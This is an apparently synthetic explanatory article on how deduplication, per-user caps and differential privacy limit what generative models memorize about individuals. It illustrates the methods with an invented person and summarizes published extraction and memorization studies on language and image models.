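# Limiting how much any one individual can shape what a generative model learns

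## How one person's data enters a generative model

Generative models, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, produce text, images, audio or other material similar to what they learned from. That material includes people's writing and pictures of them, so a model can sometimes reproduce a particular person's words, a fact about them or their face. Developers have three main ways to limit one individual's influence on training. They can remove duplicate material (deduplication), cap the number of items that come from or concern each person, or train with differential privacy (DP), which mathematically limits how much the trained model can depend on one chosen unit of data, such as everything from a single account.

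### How training works

Training data consists of examples. For a language model, an example is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for an image generator, it is usually an image with its caption. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright and generative AI, points out that a developer may split one long text across several examples. A person who wrote one book may therefore account for hundreds of examples.

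The model is a network of simple computing nodes, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights or parameters. Given the start of a sequence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad that prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 percent gives a loss of about 4.6, and 90 percent gives about 0.1. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program uses it to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and this step is called an update. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models pick up causal structure from text, describes the process as a descent through a landscape whose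 height is the loss.

In practice, the training program averages the gradients from a batch of examples before each update to the model's weights. In a batch of 1,000, each gradient counts for a thousandth of the average, but larger gradients affect the average more, and examples that the model predicts badly often have larger gradients. A person's data affects the model through this average. The update leaves the weights slightly different from what they would otherwise have been, and the model keeps no separate record of the person.

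A trained model can still contain the original text. Developers often describe their models as learning patterns or statistical correlations, but *The Files are in the Computer* answers that a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe a particular training example perfectly. Such detail can build up through repetition. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed individual sequences through the training of the Pythia language models. Memorization coincided with aligned gradients, meaning updates that pushed the weights in compatible directions. For duplicated sequences, other training data pushed the weights in a different direction and caused forgetting. The researchers use this to explain why such sequences need so many copies to be memorized. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences,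 as well as duplicates, larger models and longer prompts, among the factors that raise measured memorization, so appearing only once in the training data does not by itself protect a person.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to become a general base model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In fine-tuning, developers train that model further on new data, such as a collection of radiological images, to suit it to a narrower purpose. Examples, loss, gradients and updates work the same way in both stages, and personal data can enter at either.

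### Author, subject and bystander

Consider an invented person, Ines Moreau, a physiotherapist who runs marathons. A developer's dataset contains 452 examples that have something to do with her.

She produced 400 of them herself: 300 posts under a nickname on a running forum and 100 chatbot conversations under a separate account. Chatbot conversations often become training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the May 2025 privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots still did. Work accounts often fall under different rules. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave consumer account holders a choice about training but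 excluded business and developer services from the change, so a person's private chats may be in the data while their work chats are not.

Another 40 examples are about Ines but were made by other people. Thirty are copies of a local newspaper's profile of her, each on a different website, and ten are pictures that a race photographer posted with her name in the caption. Both the law and the technical literature have terms for this distinction. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the data subject, whom the material is about, from the owner, who typically created it, and the uploader, who put it online. They audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, by examining a random 0.1 percent of it. From that sample, they estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and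 at least 100 million images of human faces that its own face-blurring tool had missed. Some people appear far more often than others. Among the well-known names they searched for, Donald Trump's came up more than twice as often as any other.

The last 12 examples are other people's records in which Ines appears. Five are her sister's chatbot conversations about insurance, each of which mentions Ines's knee surgery. The other seven are group photographs that show Ines in the back row, with captions that name other runners. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case from a published collection of emails from the energy company Enron, in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. She did not work at Enron and had written nothing. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning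 and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that people often disclose details about others when they draft emails or ask for medical advice, so chatbots collect a good deal of such material.

It isn't always clear whether a person is the subject of an example or a bystander in it. The distinction matters because a search for Ines's name would find most of the 40 examples about her but could easily miss the group photographs.

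Ines's case also shows why "example", "user" and "person" need to be kept distinct. A user is the account or author to whom a developer attributes examples, and a person is the human being whom the examples come from or concern. Ines is one person but counts as two users, with 452 examples between them. Some users also contribute far more than others. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped 240,173 Enron emails by sender. The median sender had written 2, the mean was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049. A rule that gave every email the same protection would protect that sender much less than the median one. Grouping by sender can also fail to protect the people an email is about. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a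 good recovery from surgery, which counts as Alice's data even though it reveals private information about Bob.

### Repetition, disclosure and likeness

Ines's data can resurface in more than one form. Researchers have mostly studied verbatim repetition, in which a model may repeat one of her forum posts word for word. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence as memorized when the model assigns it unusually high probability because information about it is encoded in the weights. Extraction is narrower because it also requires someone to prompt the model and get the memorized sequence as output. Matching output alone is weak evidence of memorization, because a capable model can repeat any sentence already in the prompt and can complete a stock phrase that wasn't in its training data.

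A model may also disclose a fact tied to Ines Moreau's name, such as her knee surgery, in a sentence that nobody wrote. This can harm her even if the output matches no text in the training data. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* reports that the Korean chatbot Lee Luda was accused of leaking addresses and bank account details from the KakaoTalk app messages its developer had trained it on.

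Image models may also learn to produce a person's recognizable likeness. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) defines a likeness as a depiction that identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that individual. Models that learn from pictures of many different people tend to produce average, indistinct faces, but given enough pictures of one person, a model can depict that person in settings and styles that no photograph showed. This is called imitation here, to distinguish it from memorization, which concerns specific training content.

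Limiting one of these outcomes may not limit the others. If the developer deletes 29 of the 30 copies of the newspaper profile, the model becomes less likely to recite the article. But her sister's five conversations describe the same operation in different words, so a program that looks for copies would not remove them. Brown and colleagues make this point with the Panama Papers, leaked financial files that some 300 journalists discussed in confidence for a year before publication. A model trained on the journalists' emails could learn the secret from many messages that were not near copies of one another.

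The 17 photographs of Ines pose the same problem for likeness. Deduplication keeps them all because they are all different, and a model may learn her face from them without being able to reproduce any single picture. Conversely, if a developer kept only one photograph, the model probably couldn't produce a good likeness of her in new settings, but it might still memorize that photograph if it is unusual enough. And if a model reproduces a forum post verbatim under a nickname, the post may reveal nothing that a stranger could connect to Ines.

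Limiting training data cannot prevent every privacy harm. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, count training data leakage as one of five kinds of privacy incident involving language models. A model can infer where someone lives from a photograph that a user uploads, or use web search to gather scattered public facts about a person into a profile, even if it was trained on no examples about that person.

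### Where the controls act

Developers apply deduplication and caps during data curation, when they collect, filter and clean the material. Both steps change which examples the training program processes. The table shows what happens to Ines's examples at each step, assuming that the deduplication program finds every copy of the article and that the developer then allows at most 50 examples per account, a limit that none of the other people or websites involved exceeds.

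| How Ines appears | Collected | After deduplication | After a cap of 50 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author or account holder | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Subject | 40 | 11 | 11 |
| Bystander | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 452 | 423 | 123 |

The cap mainly removes what Ines wrote herself, much of it under a nickname. It removes none of the material that others supplied, which contains her real name, her face and information about her surgery. She also keeps 100 examples of her own instead of 50, because the developer counts her two accounts as two users. To cap Ines as a person at 50, the developer would have to link those accounts and recognize her in her sister's chats and in the back row of the group photographs. For email, the list of senders and recipients would help identify the people involved. For images, the developer would have to identify faces, which raises another privacy problem.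 Ganesh and colleagues mention images as a case where the necessary attribution may be hard to obtain.

Differential privacy is applied during training, to the updates to the model's weights. In DP-SGD, the standard method, the training program computes each contribution to an update, scales down any that exceeds a fixed maximum size (clipping), and adds random noise to the sum before using it to change the weights. All of a person's examples can stay in the dataset, but the method limits how much they can change the model. The developer chooses whether a contribution is the gradient of one example or the average gradient of several examples from one user. Developers can also combine DP-SGD with a limit on each user's data. Ganesh and colleagues first select a subset of the data in which no user has more than a set number of examples, then clip and add noise during training.

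### Lower measured risk and proof

Deduplication and caps are heuristics. There are good reasons to expect them to help, and experiments can show how much they helped in a given case. A developer might train one model on the raw data and another on the deduplicated data, prompt both with the openings of known passages, and count how many each completes. The difference shows how much deduplication helped, but only for those passages, prompts and models. A passage that failed to appear may still be encoded in the weights, and Cooper and colleagues note that failure to extract a sequence is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Brown and colleagues add that attacks only improve with time, so today's results understate the risk. A cap used alone also offers no provable protection, since a model can still memorize one of the few examples that remain.

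The guarantee of differential privacy comes from the training procedure, which limits the size of each contribution and adds noise of a known strength. These two facts make it possible to calculate how much the odds of producing any particular model could shift if one unit's data changed. The calculation makes no assumption about how an attacker will query the model, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

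A differential privacy guarantee is meaningful only if the software does what the proof assumes and if epsilon and delta, the two numbers that state the guarantee's strength, are small enough to limit leakage substantially. A very large epsilon guarantees almost nothing, although the true leakage is often lower than the proven bound. A heuristic with no proof may reduce verbatim repetition more than a weak guarantee requires.

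The guarantee also depends on what the proof counts as one user's data. Brown and colleagues write that differential privacy protects privacy "to the extent that withholding one user's data from the dataset can". If the developer counts each account as a user, the guarantee separately limits what Ines's forum account, her chatbot account and her sister's account can each add to the model. Ines's 452 examples are spread over more than 30 accounts and websites, and the bound on their combined effect is far weaker than the per-account bound the developer would publish.

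## When models reproduce a specific person

Generative models reproduce some people far more readily than others. The number of copies of a person's record in the training data explains much of the difference, but model size, prompt wording and how unusual the record is also matter. Some apparent leaks are good guesses rather than memorized data, and much recent research aims to distinguish the two.

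### The extraction test

In the standard experiment, a tester splits a passage known to be in the training data into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it continues with the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token prefix followed directly by the string, and the model outputs exactly that string when given the prefix. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. The experiments used suffixes of 50 tokens, or about 25 words, and greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always produces the same continuation.

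The early results are now mostly of historical interest. *Beyond Disclosure* recounts that in 2021 researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to output training text that included people's contact details. They identified about 600 memorized examples in a 40-gigabyte dataset, which proved that leaks happen but gave little idea of how common they are. In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They deliberately filled their main sample with repeated text, taking 1,000 sequences from each range of repetition counts, up to roughly 900 copies.

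Extraction rose with the number of copies, model size and prompt length. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor added a roughly constant number of percentage points. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model reproduced 33 percent of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. The models seldom reproduced sequences with only a few copies.

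Repeated text dominated the sample, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a model memorizes from an ordinary web page. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of memorization ranging from 0.1 to 10 percent of training sequences.

The effect of prompt length matters for privacy because someone who can supply the 450 tokens before a passage already has most of the document. A stranger who types only "Ines Moreau" has much less to work with, so a high extraction rate with long prompts doesn't show what that stranger would get. Long prompts are still useful to testers because they can bring out memorized text that short ones would miss.

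### Biographies planted in the training data

Much of the text that appears hundreds of times on the web is simple or formulaic, so a model might reproduce it easily for reasons other than the repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by planting their own passages in the training data. They trained pairs of language models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. One model in each pair trained on the web text alone, and the other also trained on the planted passages.

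These included biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthplace, a birth date, a university, an occupation, an email address and a long random identifier. The researchers inserted each passage a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They also removed web documents that matched the planted text to keep their counts accurate. The biographies inserted zero times served as a control, since the model could match their details only by chance.

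When the prompt contained most of the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied or picked out the missing fact almost every time, even with only 16 copies of the biography in its training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. For someone like Ines, whose newspaper profile appears on 30 websites, pasting in the opening of the article might well produce the rest, while asking about her by name could still fail.

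The figure of 16 copies doesn't apply directly to commercial models. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the training data. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble corpus, which should dilute any one person's data. But commercial models also tend to be larger, and in Hubble the larger models memorized passages after fewer copies.

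Timing also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, planting the passages during only part of training. The finished model did not memorize the passages when all the copies appeared in the first quarter, but when they appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout. Fine-tuning always comes after pretraining, which is a reason to take particular care with personal records in fine-tuning data.

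The models reproduced some facts from the same biography more readily than others. They reproduced email addresses well from every kind of prompt. In one test they had to pick the right address from 15 similar ones, where blind guessing would succeed about 7 percent of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose correctly for 86 percent of the heavily repeated biographies. The random identifiers appeared when the prompt included the preceding text, but never from a name alone. Given only a name, the model tended to continue with a generic statement. A tester who tried only the name would have wrongly concluded that the identifier was safe.

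The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered name-only prompts more accurately than the one trained on identical text. The researchers suggest that a model memorizes the facts themselves when the wording varies, but memorizes the wording when the copies are exact. A stranger may therefore be more likely to learn about someone's operation by asking a model trained on ten different accounts of it than one trained on ten copies of the same account.

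Indirect disclosure was harder to produce. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs under random usernames in a model's training data, then gave the model a user description that had never appeared in that data and asked it to pick the matching username from ten. In the best case, with 64 copies of each log, it was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. When the model had to match a username to a description instead, its results were close to chance.

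### Recall or a good guess

Suppose a model is asked for Ines's email address and answers with her first name, a dot and her surname at Gmail. The address may be correct even if the model hasn't memorized it, because many people have addresses of that form. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* examines how often this happens. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public web dataset, and tested three multilingual models that had trained on it.

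Their method scores how much of the answer the prompt contains. In its basic form, the score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. For example, if the answer is a ten-digit phone number and the prompt includes a fax number that differs only in the last digit, the score is 0.9. The researchers then count correct answers only for prompts that score below a chosen threshold.

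The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 percent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 percent) when given the 100 tokens that preceded each one. The average overlap score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong, and the success rate was close to zero for prompts scoring below 0.5. Prompts built around a person's name produced only 172 correct addresses (0.06 percent). Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly in a standard pattern based on the name. The models could also produce correct addresses for people whose details weren't in the training data, so they can't have memorized those addresses.

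Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the leakage of personal details. That seems right for addresses that follow a pattern, but the overlap filter discards guessable addresses, including any that the model memorized. The results also come from fairly small models and from details gathered across the web, many of which probably appeared only a few times. The findings don't contradict Hubble, where the large effects came with repeated biographies and detailed prompts.

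A developer can stop a model from recalling Ines's address by removing her data, but the model can still guess an address that follows a common pattern. A correct guess also gives a stranger her address, though the stranger has less reason to trust it.

Studies of longer passages control for guessing by running the same test on text the model cannot have memorized. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6 percent of them, mainly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Cooper and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in 2026, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage to continue.

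| Length of the continuation | Passages in the training data | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens could therefore be explained by guessing, judging by the model's performance on text it had never trained on. At 50 tokens the model almost never succeeds by guessing, and even the 0.04 percent figure is probably too high, because the one later passage it completed contained older text.

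The same approach can test a single passage. To find out whether a model memorized one of Ines's forum posts, a tester would collect 5,000 posts written on the same forum after the model's training data ended. The tester would then compute the probability the model assigns to the real ending of Ines's post and of each later post. If Ines's post scores higher than all the others, the chance of a result that extreme without memorization is at most 1 in 5,001. This depends on the later posts being similar to hers in length, style and subject. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities.

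A passage can pass this test and still be almost impossible to extract. If the model outputs a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized text covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that the model would output only 12.3 percent word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting some of the rest would take several times the age of the universe, even at a thousand prompts a second. They therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes this test and can also be extracted in a practical number of attempts.

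Guessing also complicates a finding that seems to be evidence against repetition as a cause of memorization. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on private medical records from a Munich hospital, including 26,306 discharge summaries. The task was to write a follow-up plan, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the desired output. The researchers then prompted the models with the text just before a name. For Llama 3.2 1B, a name's frequency in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

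The 24 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a generous version of the test, in which the prompt included the first letter of the name and any name from the records counted as a hit. The fine-tuned model scored 11,754 hits, but the original model scored 9,638 before training on any of these records. Most of the hits were presumably common names that a language model produces anyway. The headers are more informative, and suggest that a model can fail to memorize a frequent detail when it has little to do with the task.

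### Photographs from image generators

Most of the research on images concerns diffusion models. In training, the program adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a caption.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the best-known attack, on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on 160 million images. To find near copies among the training images, the researchers used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, because comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too long. They treated two images as near copies if their lists were very similar. They then selected the 350,000 images with the most copies and prompted Stable Diffusion with each one's caption 500 times, generating 175 million pictures.

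The model starts from different noise each time, so 500 pictures generated from the same caption will normally differ. If at least ten of them were nearly identical, the researchers treated those as likely copies of something the model had stored. They then compared these pictures with the training images and found that 94 were copies by a strict measure of pixel distance. They identified 13 more by eye, which makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109.

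People were the main subject of 58 percent of the extracted images. In some cases, a name alone was enough to prompt the model to reproduce an image. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reprints one example, a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz that had been her Wikipedia profile picture. Stable Diffusion returned it almost unchanged.

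Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near copies in the training data. The researchers searched only among heavily copied images, so this doesn't show that photographs with fewer copies are safe. A very small share of the dataset can be enough, since 100 copies made up less than one millionth of it. Even among images chosen for having many copies, the attack recovered only about one in 3,000.

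The count leaves out imitation. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an easily recognizable picture of him, but the researchers did not count it because it wasn't close to any single training image. How many different photographs a model needs to produce such a likeness is a separate question that matters for caps.

Image researchers also have to control for coincidence. When the same team trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, the closest matches between generated and training images were nearly all plain blue skies and green landscapes. The team therefore counted a generated picture as copied only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next-closest training images. By that standard, 16 models together reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 percent of the dataset.

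*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain when diffusion models memorize. A model with unlimited capacity that perfectly met the training objective would output only training images. Real models have limited capacity, so the researchers compared two idealized ones. The first stores as many training images as it can, and the second captures the general pattern behind the data. They predicted that a trained model would begin to memorize at the size where storing images gives the lower training loss. In experiments on synthetic data, memorization began very close to the predicted size. This agrees with Hubble's finding that memorization depends on the model and the whole dataset together, though nobody can yet use the theory to tell whether a commercial image generator has memorized a given photograph.

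Image generators usually make two predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture fits the caption. This difference is abnormally large for captions tied to memorized images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that the resulting jumps between steps distinguish these captions from ordinary ones almost perfectly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Limiting the jumps reduced the rate of memorized output to zero in their tests. The limit applies only during generation and doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without it can still get the memorized image.

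There is less evidence on newer image generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a related method called rectified flow, which moves from noise to image along nearly straight paths. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained small models of this kind and could tell training images from unseen ones, most easily at the halfway point between noise and image. Training less often on the middle of the path made the training images harder to identify without making the generated pictures worse. The experiments show that these models retain traces of particular images, but detecting a trace is much easier than recovering someone's photograph.

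### Unusual records

A model can memorize a record without seeing many copies of it. If a forum post gives ordinary advice about running shoes, thousands of other posts help the model predict it, so storing that post would barely lower the training loss. But if a post describes a rare complication after knee surgery, no other example helps much. The loss on that post starts high, and the model can lower it only by encoding details of the post itself. According to earlier research cited by Szep and colleagues, some memorization of this kind helps a model handle rare cases, so developers can't simply treat it as a defect to train away.

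The 2023 image study looked directly for such cases in Stable Diffusion and in Imagen, a Google model that was not public and had more than twice as many parameters. For both models, the study ranked training images by their average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbors, as measured by CLIP, and tried to extract the most isolated ones.

| Model | Images chosen for | Images tried | Reproduced |
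|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Most copies | 350,000 | 94 |
| Imagen | Most copies | 1,000 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion | Most unusual | 10,000 | 0 |
| Imagen | Most unusual | 500 | 3 |

The three unusual images that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once in its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* attributes the difference between the models to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. The first two rows exaggerate that difference because the Imagen test used only the most copied images. Within Imagen, the attack succeeded on 2.3 percent of the most copied images and 0.6 percent of the most unusual ones, so copies were the stronger cause.

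Language models show related effects. In Hubble, one planted copy of a test question raised average accuracy on several sets of questions for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The gain was small and concerned answers to questions, not whole passages. *TRAP* (2026) varied how hard it was to find a general rule in the training data. When the model could not learn the rule, harder rules led to more memorization, provided training continued past the point of best performance on unseen data. Memorization kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes through the data as it needed to reach that point. Stopping at the point of best performance avoided much of the memorization but not all of it.

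A model that makes 20 passes over a hospital's records also processes each patient's file 20 times, even if the dataset contains only one copy of it. A record is unusual because of its contents, which may have nothing to do with how well known the person is. A private individual who appears once, in an odd photograph or with a rare diagnosis, can be at greater risk of being reproduced than someone with dozens of ordinary posts.

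## Removing duplicate text and images

The simplest deduplication method computes a hash of each document, a short number derived from its full text, and deletes documents whose hashes match. Changing one character produces a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies. Ines Moreau's newspaper profile appears on 30 websites, each with its own menus and adverts around the article, so hashing whole pages would find no duplicates. Developers therefore also search for passages repeated inside documents, and for documents or images that are similar but not identical.

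### Repeated passages

C4, a web dataset used to train many language models, has about 360 million documents, so comparing every pair would take some 65 quadrillion comparisons. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) avoided this by sorting. They joined all the examples into one long sequence and listed its suffixes, meaning the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order. This sorted list is called a suffix array. For the word "banana", it is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two suffixes that begin with "ana", which occurs twice in the word, are next to each other in the list.

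Two copies of a paragraph end up side by side in the same way. The program goes through the list once, compares each suffix with its neighbor and records any pair that share at least their first 50 tokens. It then cuts the shared passage from one of the two examples and keeps everything else. In C4, 7.18 percent of the tokens belonged to a repeated passage at least this long, even though the dataset's creators had already removed duplicate paragraphs. One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times.

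Building a single suffix array for trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually split the data into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. This misses duplicates that are in different shards. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect in an idealized case where copies fall into shards at random and the program deletes a passage from any shard that holds two or more copies. With N shards and C copies, the expected fraction of copies that survives is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With 100 shards, almost no copies of a passage that appears 1,000 times would survive, but about 22 of the 30 copies of Ines's profile would. The procedure therefore removes most copies of spam and website boilerplate, but leaves most copies of text repeated only as often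 as a private person's material might be.

### Similar documents

MinHash, the usual method for whole documents, treats each document as a set of short overlapping word sequences, such as every run of five words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, J, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If two web pages each contain the same 600-word profile of Ines and 200 words of their own, they share about 600 of 1,000 distinct sequences, so J is about 0.6.

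Calculating J for every pair would again take too long, so the program estimates it from short signatures. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to every word sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, so their minimums match with probability J. Repeating this with other hash functions gives each document a signature of many numbers.

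The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. A given band matches with probability J^r. All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − J^r)^b, so the probability that the program compares the documents is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 rows, a pair with J = 0.8 matches in any one band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that it matches in none of the 20 is about 0.0004, so the program compares the pair with probability 0.9996. At J = 0.5 the probability is 0.47, and at J = 0.3 it is 0.05. Other settings give quite different probabilities. The table adds the settings of Lee and colleagues and of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918.

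| Setting | J = 0.3 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.6 | J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 rows | 5% | 47% | 80% | 99.96% |
| 8 bands of 8 rows (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 0.05% | 3% | 13% | 77% |
| 450 bands of 20 rows (Lee and colleagues) | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 1.6% | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues then calculated how much of one document in a pair would have to change to produce the other, and counted the two as duplicates only if more than 80 percent could stay the same. The two pages with Ines's profile would score about 75 percent, so both would remain, although a suffix array could still find the article inside them. The program then links matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of exact hashes, MinHash and edit distance for a recent language model. The model's developers skipped the edit-distance check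 for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, and accepted that they would delete some documents by mistake.

MinHash is bad at detecting a short text inside a long one. If a 2,000-word forum page quotes one of Ines's 200-word posts in full, J is only about 0.1 and the program will almost never compare the two. MinHash removed only 0.225 percent of the Polish collection, but when the developers checked 2,944 sampled documents afterwards, about 6 percent still had at least half their content elsewhere in the collection.

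Deduplication can also make the opposite mistake and produce false matches. Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found in C4 was computer-generated and differed only in details such as names, places and dates. Race-result pages that differ only in the runner's name and time could easily form one cluster, and whether Ines's page is kept would have nothing to do with her privacy. Long documents cause false matches too. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes this problem with a related method, SimHash, which flagged about 0.7 percent of documents. The developers stopped using it to delete documents longer than 6,000 characters and searched those for repeated passages instead. They found that 21.67 percent of the data was duplicated, so a developer's statement that a dataset "has been deduplicated" means little unless it includes the method.

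### Similar images

According to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, developers of image models in 2023 commonly removed only images with identical web addresses and captions. Newer pipelines go further. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 104 million, mostly by filtering for size and quality. They removed duplicates by first dropping repeated web addresses and then comparing perceptual hashes, which record the coarse pattern of a picture. Compressing or resizing a picture usually changes its hash very little, but cropping or mirroring it can change the hash completely.

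For those cases they used SSCD, a neural network other researchers had trained to detect copied images. Like CLIP, it turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and edited versions of the same picture get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. For each image, they looked up the 64 nearest neighbors, treated any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.75 as duplicates, and kept the version with the best resolution and aesthetic score. This removed another 5.22 million images.

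Developers disagree about the threshold. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) linked two images only if their similarity was above 0.9, then kept one image from each linked group. Stable Diffusion 3's developers tested a threshold of 0.5 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). To save time, they first sorted the images into 16,000 clusters and searched only within each. A threshold of 0.9 leaves more cropped and recolored copies of a portrait in the data, while one of 0.5 is more likely to delete a photograph that nobody copied.

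### How much less the models repeat

Lee and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions of it. Two other teams later tested the same models in different ways.

| Test | Original C4 | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated tokens copied from the data, no prompt | 1.93% | 0.14% |
| Distinct training passages in a million generated texts | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
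| Passages completed from their opening, fewer than 35 copies | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The first row comes from Lee and colleagues, who had each model write 100,000 texts and counted the tokens that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. Removing similar documents with MinHash did nearly as well, at 0.19 percent. The second row comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), which also found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This helps explain why removing duplicates reduced copied output so sharply.

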